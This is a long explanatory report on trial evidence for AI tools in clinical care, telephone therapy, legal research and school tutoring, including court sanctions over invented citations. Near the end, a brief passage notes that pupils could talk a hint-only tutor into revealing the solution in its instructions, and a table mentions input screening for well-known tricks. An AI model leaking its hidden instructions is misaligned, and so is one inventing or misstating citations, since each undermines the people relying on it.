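Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic has received poor care but will probably be well within a week. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but a 14-day follow-up can't detect that benefit. Patients also have to fill the prescription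 and take the medicine, which an alert in the clinic's software can't ensure.

A rough calculation shows that preventing many treatment errors may prevent only a few treatment failures. The 2025 study implies that AI Consult prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. Suppose that one in 20 of these would have caused a treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent about 0.35 failures per 100 visits, lowering the failure rate from 2% to about 1.6%. Over a year, that would prevent many failed treatments across a large clinic network, but the randomised trial was far too small to detect such a reduction reliably because it was planned around a fall from 2% to 1%.

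The number of patients a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agweyu and colleagues also allowed for patients of the same officer being alike, which multiplies the number by 1.5, and for losing touch with 10% of patients. Under those assumptions, the totals for both groups are roughly:

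| Change the trial should detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.6% | 58,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death falls from 0.37% to 0.30% | 356,000 |

Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. The last row uses the event rates from the Penda trial, in which 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group had the event. In simulations for that trial, detecting modest differences in such rare events likewise required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

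Few hospitals could run a trial of that size for each tool, let alone each new version. Lenz expects sample sizes to be a challenge for the FDA's confirmation methods too. Trials would be more practical if they measured outcomes that are common, matter to patients and depend closely on the decision the tool is meant to improve. A trial of a tool that helps manage high blood pressure, for example, could measure blood pressure after six months. Almost every patient would contribute useful information, whereas in the Penda trial 98% of patients had no treatment failure. The abnormal test results in Kano are another example, because a clinician can't improve them by writing a better note.

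Process measures still help explain why a tool fails. In the Penda trial, low adherence to red alerts suggests working on how officers respond to them before changing the model. In Kano, health workers followed bad advice almost as readily as good advice, so higher adherence alone might not have helped.

### Therapy by telephone

Clinicians in Nairobi and Kano could reject the model's advice before it affected a patient. There is less evidence on systems that treat patients directly. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, describes Unpacked, an AI voice agent from the company Limbic that gives US Medicare patients with depression a structured talking therapy in 20-minute phone calls. The FDA has not authorised it, but allows it on the market under a pilot programme called TEMPO. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, review sessions and receive safety alerts in real time, but they don't approve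 each reply before the patient hears it.

Limbic surrounds a general language model with software that screens each message from the patient, routes people at risk to a human, and checks the model's reply before the patient hears it. In a randomised study, 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry had one session with a human therapist, a general model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians, who didn't know whether a human or an AI had conducted each session, scored the transcripts on a standard scale of therapist competence. The models averaged 3.2 alone and 4.5 with Limbic's software, and with the software they also scored higher than the human therapists.

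This is good evidence that the surrounding software improves a session, and it supports the FDA's plan to test the whole product. But as Giese points out, competence in a transcript is a process measure. One session with a volunteer who reports no risk of self-harm is also very different from a course of treatment for depression.

The published results also do not show what share of risky messages the safety screen misses. The component that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others has an F1 score of 0.69. A screen would get that score if it caught 69% of risky messages and 69% of its alarms were correct, or if it caught 95% of risky messages and nearly half its alarms were false. The second screen would be much safer for patients but would give clinicians more false alarms. Limbic excludes patients with suicidal thoughts from the service, which lowers the risk, but such thoughts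 can begin during treatment.

Limbic still has to show that patients' depression improves. The TEMPO pilot lets companies collect much of their evidence after launch, so some of the patients who provide that evidence will be using the product before anyone knows how well it works.

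## Evidence from legal work

A doctor may never learn whether a treatment made the difference, but anyone with an internet connection can check whether a court case exists. Law therefore offers unusually clear evidence about invented facts. Other legal errors are harder to spot, because a citation can point to a real case and still mislead. A lawyer can depend on a citation only if it meets four conditions:

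| Condition | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | A case that no court ever decided | Look it up in an official database |
| It says what the lawyer claims | A quotation that appears nowhere in the judgment | Read the relevant passage |
| It is still good law | A ruling that a higher court has since overruled | Use a citator, a service that lists how later cases treated it |
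| It applies in this court | A Texas ruling on tenancy, cited in a California eviction | Check the jurisdiction and the court's rank |

A citation can meet all four conditions and still damage the case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. Lawyers can't find these mistakes by checking a database, so they have to think the argument through.

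### An invented case in the High Court

*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment by two judges of the English High Court, traces an invented citation from filing to sanction. Mr Ayinde had challenged the council for not housing him while it reviewed his homelessness case. His barrister, who was still in training, wrote that the law "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, although the word in the statute is "may". She cited *El Gendi v Camden*, a case that does not exist, with a 2020 reference number that belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Four other cases in the same document were also invented.

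In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. The law centre that had hired the barrister asked her for copies, which she never supplied. In March it sent the council a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes "cosmetic errors". The council then asked for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own conduct. In April a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. In June the High Court found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against her, but decided not to, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. The court referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

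Nobody established where the fake case *El Gendi* came from. The barrister denied using AI for research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought that either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer appealing a drug offender's sentence admitted using AI. A member of his staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and the tool drafted the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The appeal judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

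Every authority in the brief was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also said the court had reversed a tougher sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, but the court had upheld that sentence. The judges removed the lawyer from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

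This kind of error, in which the source is real but does not support the claim, is called misgrounding. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that a brief in another Sixth Circuit case cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect knowingly false statements of fact, which is the opposite of the rule in that case.

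Retrieval-augmented generation is better at preventing invented cases than misgrounding, because the model can still misstate a real document. Some vendors have called their products hallucination-free because they link to real cases. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford pointed out that, by this definition, a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and never hallucinate.

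In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, warned that misgrounding (misstating what a real case says) may be more dangerous in the long run than fabrication, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice it. A lawyer can identify a case as invented with a one-minute search, but may have to read 30 pages to find that a ruling has been misstated.

### What a count of cases can show

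Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. The list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content, as well as some in which AI use was only alleged.

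Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, analysed the list in October and found 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. About four in five of the 587 didn't identify the tool. ChatGPT was the most common tool in the rest, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers.

The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered". The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the figures for recent quarters may still rise as he adds older decisions. He added 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November but had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably from earlier quarters.

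Counts of bad filings don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If courts found problems in 400 AI-assisted filings in a quarter, that would be 1% of 40,000 such filings but only 0.01% of 4 million. Researchers have tried to estimate the total with software that detects AI-written text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, up from near zero in 2022. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the Stanford team had to calibrate its estimates against filings with known hallucinations. Light editing can also make AI-written text harder to detect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to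 4.6%.

If AI drafting is still spreading while the number of bad filings falls, the rate of detected errors per AI-assisted filing is probably falling too. But the rate of undetected errors may not be falling. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their opponents' brief. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a fee dispute in Mississippi, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which both sides filed citations that AI had invented. Courts rely on each side to check the other, which works less well when neither side reads the cases.

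Even counts for one country depend on what the compiler includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. Journalists who searched published judgments from England and Wales found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). These cases show how courts respond to errors and that errors get past lawyers, including those with specialist tools, but a law firm can't use the counts to work out how often its own tool will get a case wrong.

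### Tests of legal research tools

To measure an error rate, researchers have to choose the questions and check every answer. Magesh and colleagues tested AI research tools this way in 2024, using products from the two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Those figures include misgrounding, where an answer cites a source that doesn't support its claim. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have had about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors were independent.

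The products and their underlying models have changed since, so these rates describe earlier versions. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged in June 2026 that the rates may have fallen, but said it knew of no more recent independent data.

The testing company Vals AI published a different comparison in October 2025. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions (*Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). All four scored higher than a comparison group of lawyers, but they had more trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*). ChatGPT scored close to the specialist products overall. Its main weakness was the quality of its sources, where the specialist products led by six points (Mondaq, *Human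 vs Machine vs Legal Machine*). This gap matters because lawyers need good sources to check an answer.

The result is weak evidence about the tools most large firms use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Companies that expect a poor score have a reason to stay out, so voluntary tests may make a market look better than it is. On the other hand, the products had to answer each question without follow-up prompts, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025), and a lawyer who asked a second question might have got a better answer.

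*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of how AI tools affect legal work. Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, vLex's Vincent AI (which uses retrieval), or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity (quality relative to time taken) in five of the six tasks, by about 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

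This result is better than the one in Wu and colleagues' study, where doctors often left out good advice from the model. Drafting may suit AI assistance better because the model's text can go straight into the finished work, though this also lets invented quotations through. The participants were students with set assignments, and the models are several generations old. A trial with practising lawyers and current tools would be more useful, especially if it recorded how long they spent checking the output.

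### Lawyers and the duty to check

Lawyers work under the strictest safeguards. The Ninth Circuit explained that a lawyer breaks its rules by signing and filing a brief with false citations, whatever their source, not by using AI for research or drafting. The lawyer who signs a brief must read every authority in it. In *LNU*, law graduates without a licence wrote the briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases. The firm said it banned AI, but the ban didn't help anyone catch the errors. The court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, largely because they had repeatedly blamed the errors on typing mistakes.

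Delegating the work is no defence in England either. Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs* reports that one firm blamed an administrator for two invented cases and still had to pay costs. In a case that the High Court heard together with *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research in a claim for £89.4 million. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist.

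Lawyers already had plenty of professional guidance on using AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, warned about hallucinations in 2023, and the Bar Council told barristers in January 2024 not to take a model's output on trust. The High Court concluded that guidance alone was not enough, and asked heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps. It also doubted that telling a model not to answer when unsure makes much difference. The main safeguard it identified was checking the output against an authoritative source.

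Checking reduces the time that AI saves. A model might save three hours on a brief with 30 citations, but reading the relevant part of each case, at five minutes each, would take two and a half hours. A careful lawyer would have read those cases anyway, so she still saves time. Skipping the reading would save more, so lawyers are constantly tempted to skip it.

### Judges and prosecutors

No opponent checks a judge's draft before it takes effect. England's guidance for judges, updated in April 2025, calls AI a poor way to find new information that the user can't verify. The EU classifies AI that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk. The main remaining safeguard is an appeal, which costs money and depends on someone noticing the error.

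In *Ayinde* the council had provided housing before the costs hearing, and in *LNU* the clients won despite their lawyers' briefs. But in both cases someone caught the error. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted an order that one side's lawyer had drafted, including its bogus citations. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* quotes an expert who expects more such cases, because busy judges often rely on lawyers to draft orders.

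Prosecutors also make decisions that nobody outside their office reviews at the time. In April 2026 a senior English prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent court decision three times (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child*, 2026). The citation apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to the Guardian. The boy's lawyers could discover the error only after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the reasons in October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the outcome. The service had already put another fictitious case before the court (Rose, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, 2026).

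### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves account for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill AI's analysis. They have no professional training and no licence to lose, and many don't know where to look up a case. One woman before an English tax tribunal had never heard of the free websites that publish its decisions.

Courts tend to treat honest mistakes leniently. The Court of Appeal in London cleared a mother of any intention to mislead after she cited authorities that did not exist (Law Society of Ireland, *London court absolves mother after AI use*, 2025). But Quebec's appeal court ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 plus her legal costs for knowingly citing fake cases from ChatGPT (Schmitz, *Quebec Appeal Court dings family self-rep $1K plus costs*, 2026).

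Many more people now go to court without a lawyer. Their share of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*. AI may be part of the reason. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that, in a random sample of 1,600 court documents, the share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. It also reports that one US judge and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

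### The case for looser conditions

Supporters of looser conditions argue that, for people who can't afford a lawyer, a chatbot should be compared with having no lawyer. A tenant without advice may miss her hearing or submit a written response that never mentions her legal defence. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten could leave her much better off, and a rule that demanded a lawyer's standard of accuracy would mostly protect people who already have lawyers.

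This is a strong argument for letting people use AI to understand a letter or put events in order. It is weaker for legal research and deadlines, where the tenant can't tell which answers are wrong. Access to a chatbot also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Bean and colleagues' health study, members of the public who used one did no better than the control group. Some of the harm also falls on other people. An English tribunal heard a taxpayer's AI-assisted argument, which cited several real cases that didn't support it. The tribunal warned that such material raises litigants' hopes and wastes the time of the court and the other side.

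A better compromise is to loosen the rules on who may provide legal help while keeping strict rules on what the AI system may do. England has tried this with Garfield, an AI-based law firm that helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025, it said that the system could not propose case law and would need the client's approval before taking a step, and that named solicitors would be accountable for its output.

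These limits remove the best-known source of invented citations and give the client someone to hold responsible. They suit debt claims, which are repetitive and usually depend on invoices and dates. They would be harder to apply to a homelessness case like Mr Ayinde's, which depended on the exact meaning of a statute. Garfield serves the creditor. If it makes claims much cheaper to bring, more people will have to defend one, and many will use a general chatbot without these limits.

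## Evidence from education

A doctor or lawyer who gets a correct answer from a model usually has what they need, but a pupil may not. Teachers set equations so that pupils learn to solve them. If a chatbot does the work, the exercise fails even when every answer is correct.

Pupils' performance with an AI tool can move in the opposite direction from their learning, which is what they can do later without it. Suppose one group practises alone and gets 50% of the problems right, while another practises with a chatbot and gets 80% right. A week later, on a test without the chatbot, the first group scores 60% and the second scores 50%. A school that looked only at the practice scores would conclude that the chatbot worked. A study therefore has to measure both performance and learning, and compare the pupils with others who spent the same time practising without AI. Ideally, it also tests them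 again weeks later on problems they haven't seen.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched a collection that held more than 800 papers as of October 2025. Only 20 gave strong causal evidence, and none of those measured effects on pupils in US schools. Several large trials have come out since.

### Answers or hints

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned what each class could use during practice.

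One group had only books and notes. A second had a plain chatbot, GPT-4 with an instruction to help with the problem. The third used the same model with a longer prompt containing the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full answer. The scores below, out of 100, combine the first group's average with the estimated effect of each tutor.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
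|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores, although a small gain or loss is within the margin of error.

When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it got only 51% right. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem didn't make pupils noticeably worse at the matching exam problem, so wrong answers probably weren't the main cause of the lower exam scores. Most pupils just asked for the solution. They seem to have copied it without reading closely, since arithmetic errors, which they could have caught, lowered their practice scores about as much as logical errors. A current model would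 make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but that would give pupils more reason to copy.

Pupils misjudged how the chatbots affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Schools can therefore use surveys to find out whether pupils like an AI tutor, but not to judge reliably whether it helps them learn.

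The hint-giving version also had the solutions, which the plain version lacked, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so the results don't show what they remembered a month later.

### A tutor in between

Other trials put a trained person between the model and the pupil. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), the AI suggested replies to human tutors in an online chat, and the tutors chose and edited them. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was nine points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

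Google and the British company Eedi let Google's LearnLM model write replies to pupils, with a human tutor approving each one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the software gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor, who either worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The tutors accepted 76.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts with almost no changes, and found factual errors in five.

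The most useful result comes from the first question of the next topic, which pupils answered without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after supervised AI tutoring, 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after a written hint. AI tutoring's 5.5-point lead over human tutoring is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial switched pupils between human and AI tutors from one chat to the next, so it couldn't measure the cumulative effect of either kind of tutoring over a term.

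Eedi and Google DeepMind therefore ran a larger trial in which each pupil kept the same kind of help for ten weeks. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that 1,179 pupils in ten schools took part. Pupils with a human or AI tutor answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for those with the standard written help. The AI no longer had its earlier lead over human tutors. On Star Maths, a broad standardised test that 916 pupils took before and after, neither kind of tutoring improved scores more than the written help did.

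Despite this disappointing result, the pupils may still have learned something from their tutors. The sessions totalled about five hours of maths, and tutored pupils covered fewer topics in more depth, which a broad test may not reward. Girls seemed to benefit from tutoring while boys may have done worse with it, though this difference between subgroups could be due to chance. Since September, Eedi has been testing a version in which the AI talks to pupils directly and a person steps in only if a conversation goes wrong. This test involves more than 15,000 pupils.

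### Tutors that students ignore

A well-designed AI tutor can't help pupils who don't talk to it. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used Khan Academy's practice problems and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial maths sessions. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are) over a school year. A gain of 0.1 SD would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Khan Academy's practice problems produce about the same gain without AI. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but they seldom used it and rarely discussed maths with it.

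At a large US public university, an AI tutor seems to have drawn students away from the rest of the course. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile, and cut activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. If instructors counted online work towards the grade, part of the fall may reflect missed assignments rather than weaker knowledge. With only 30 instructors, differences between them could also have affected the results considerably.

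*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students did better in supervised, in-person exams. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. An instructor can tie a tool to next week's problem set, which gives students a reason to use it as part of the course. That may explain the different results, though the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

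### Why a plain chatbot sometimes helps

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the groups could use ChatGPT, with no special instructions. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was just short of statistical significance.

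The most likely reason for the contrast with Turkey is what the students asked for. About six in ten of those who used AI mainly wanted explanations. The few who had it do the writing submitted essays that graders rated 1.50 SD above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were 0.14 SD below. There were probably fewer than ten of these students, and they chose to work that way, so this alone is weak evidence. But Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments that steered people towards a particular way of using the same tool, for example by withholding answers. In four of them, steering people towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores. The subject matters too, because reading a good explanation can teach a student a fact but doesn't give them practice at solving equations.

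The comparison group explains some of the remaining disagreement. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues had 194 students alternate between an AI tutor at home and an active-learning class over two weeks. The students learned more from the AI, by an estimated 0.73 to 1.3 SD, and the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that they also found it more engaging. The instructors had written detailed instructions for each lesson, and students were tested right after the lesson. Students at such a selective university may also need less supervision than a 13-year-old. A large effect on an immediate test of one lesson isn't comparable with a small effect on a year of maths.

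Averaging such different trials gives a modest benefit, which Contractor and Reyes put at 0.19 SD across 14 other studies, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. They also cite a median of 0.10 SD for educational interventions in general. *StudentBench* (2026) reported that AI and human tutors were equivalent on material from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, but it counted differences of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, more than twice that median.

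Most pupils use AI for homework, unsupervised and outside any trial. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) studied ten years of data from ALEKS, a maths program made by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school pupils, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Learning on those problems also weakened. The study was not randomised. However, a general decline in effort after the pandemic should have affected both kinds of problem.

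### Marking and admissions

A marking tool does not have to teach anyone, so its accuracy is again what matters. As with model graders in medicine, developers can check whether the model agrees with teachers about as often as teachers agree with each other.

Good agreement with human graders on average isn't enough for marking an individual pupil. Contractor and Reyes had a language model grade essays alongside people, and their conclusions held with either set of marks. But they only needed the average for each group of students, and random errors largely cancel out in an average but not in the single mark a pupil gets.

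Errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose a model marks work out of 20 and gives pupils who write in a second language two marks too few, but marks everyone else correctly. If these second-language pupils make up a tenth of the year group, the average error is only 0.2 marks. But if the pass mark is 10, all of them who deserved a 10 or 11 fail.

Admissions errors are even harder to find, because a university sees how the applicants it admits perform but not how those it rejects would have done. If a model wrongly rejects good applicants from small rural schools, the university's records won't show the error. If a developer trains the next version on those decisions, that version may repeat it.

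An appeal can correct a wrong mark if the pupil knows that a model was involved and suspects an error. UK data protection law requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic. To make the appeal useful, a teacher should mark the work again without seeing the model's mark. Schools would also benefit from re-marking a random sample, because few pupils complain about a mark that is too high and some families are much more willing to complain than others.

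### Accusations of cheating

Software that detects AI-written text can identify wholesale copying fairly well. In Contractor and Reyes' study, the detector Pangram flagged 85.7% of the text from students who had AI do the work, but also 21.3% of the text from those who mostly asked for explanations. It flagged 6.6% of the text from students who weren't allowed to use AI. Some of them may have broken the rule, and others may write like a chatbot.

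Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false accusations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 18 human-written essays, so one in six accused pupils is innocent. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 20 human-written essays, so more than half of the accused pupils are innocent.

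AI detectors have also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Liang and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American pupils. Newer detectors are much better. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 test in which Pangram produced almost no false positives. But a school may have bought a worse detector, which will probably keep flagging a pupil whose natural style triggers it. Paraphrasing can also defeat detectors, so pupils who cheat carefully are the least likely to be caught.

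A pupil can't easily prove that she wrote an essay herself. An AI detector's score can reasonably prompt a teacher to look at the pupil's drafts and ask her to explain the essay, but it is far too weak as evidence to justify a penalty. Supervised work avoids most of the problem. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) suggests a return to in-person exams for courses that mainly test factual knowledge, and advises teachers to assume that students will use AI on anything they do at home. Supervised exams also measure how much pupils have learned.

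### What England expects of school products

The most detailed official requirements are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England. The standards are guidance, mainly for companies that supply schools. The department first issued them in January 2025 and a year later added sections on thinking, emotional development, mental health and manipulation.

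| Concern | What a product should do |
|---|---|
| Doing the pupil's thinking | Start with hints, ask for an attempt, and show a full solution only after a genuine one. Report to teachers how often pupils hand over the work. |
| Emotional dependence | Avoid "I think", human-like characters and lines such as "You can trust me", except for characters in short role plays. Enforce time limits that pupils can't bypass. |
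| Distress | Look for signs such as mentions of self-harm or sudden night-time use, direct the pupil to a person, and alert the school's safeguarding lead. |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt and anything designed to prolong use. |

The rules on thinking closely resemble the prompt for the hint-giving tutor in Turkey. That tutor avoided the harm of the plain chatbot but didn't raise exam scores, so a product that meets the standards may still not help students learn more. Suppliers must support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", but the standards don't explicitly require a test without the tool.

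Products can also withhold too much help. Under the standards, they should not give complete worked examples by default, but beginners often learn well by studying one before trying a problem themselves. In the first Eedi trial, 44.3% of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. A frustrated pupil can open a general chatbot at home, where the school's settings don't apply.

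The rules on emotional dependence rest on less evidence. Fesler and colleagues found that causal research had barely examined AI's effects on pupils' emotional and social development. According to the Department for Education, the education secretary cited high-profile cases that suggested a link between conversational AI and self-harm when she announced the update. Precaution makes sense because an AI maths tutor can work almost as well without simulating friendship. However, monitoring for distress requires software to analyse what pupils write in private. The standards try to limit this intrusion by restricting what products store and who can see it.

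Marking gets much less attention. The standards list it as a use, and under them suppliers should test their products and handle complaints about safety. But they set no minimum for a tool's agreement with human markers and no limit on how much its errors may differ between groups. A school that buys a marking tool has to check both itself. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspects that many of the tools pupils already use directly in schools don't yet meet the new rules.

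## Limiting what the system may do

Under England's standards for school products, an AI tutor should withhold the full solution until a pupil has made a genuine attempt. The developer can train the model to give hints, the supplier can write "give hints, never the full answer" in its instructions, or ordinary software can keep the solution off the screen until the pupil has submitted some working.

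Limits trained into a model apply in every product built on it and cover situations that nobody listed in advance. But only the developer can change them, and an update may do so without the school's knowledge. A supplier can edit written instructions in minutes, but they only make some replies more likely. The tutor in Turkey relied on written instructions to give hints rather than answers. Those instructions also contained the solution, so a pupil could have got it by persuading the model to reveal it.

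Software enforces a limit no matter what the pupil types, and engineers can test it like any other program. But someone has to define the limit exactly. A program can easily check that the answer box contains text, but not that the pupil made a genuine attempt.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a housing charity runs a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. A tenant uploads a photo of a letter and writes, "Landlord wants me out, how long have I got?" The request passes through five layers.

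| Layer | What happens | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | A small classifier checks the message and the letter | Threats of violence, mentions of self-harm, well-known tricks | Unusual wording, and danger that emerges over several messages |
| Instructions on scope | The charity's text limits the model to housing and tells it to ask for missing facts | Most requests outside the charity's work | Persistent users, and lodgers who describe themselves as tenants |
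| Retrieval | Software fetches the charity's current page on eviction notices | Out-of-date rules that the model learned in training | Questions that no page answers, and searches that return the wrong page |
| Generation | The model drafts a reply | Requests that the developer trained it to refuse | Fluent mistakes on permitted topics |
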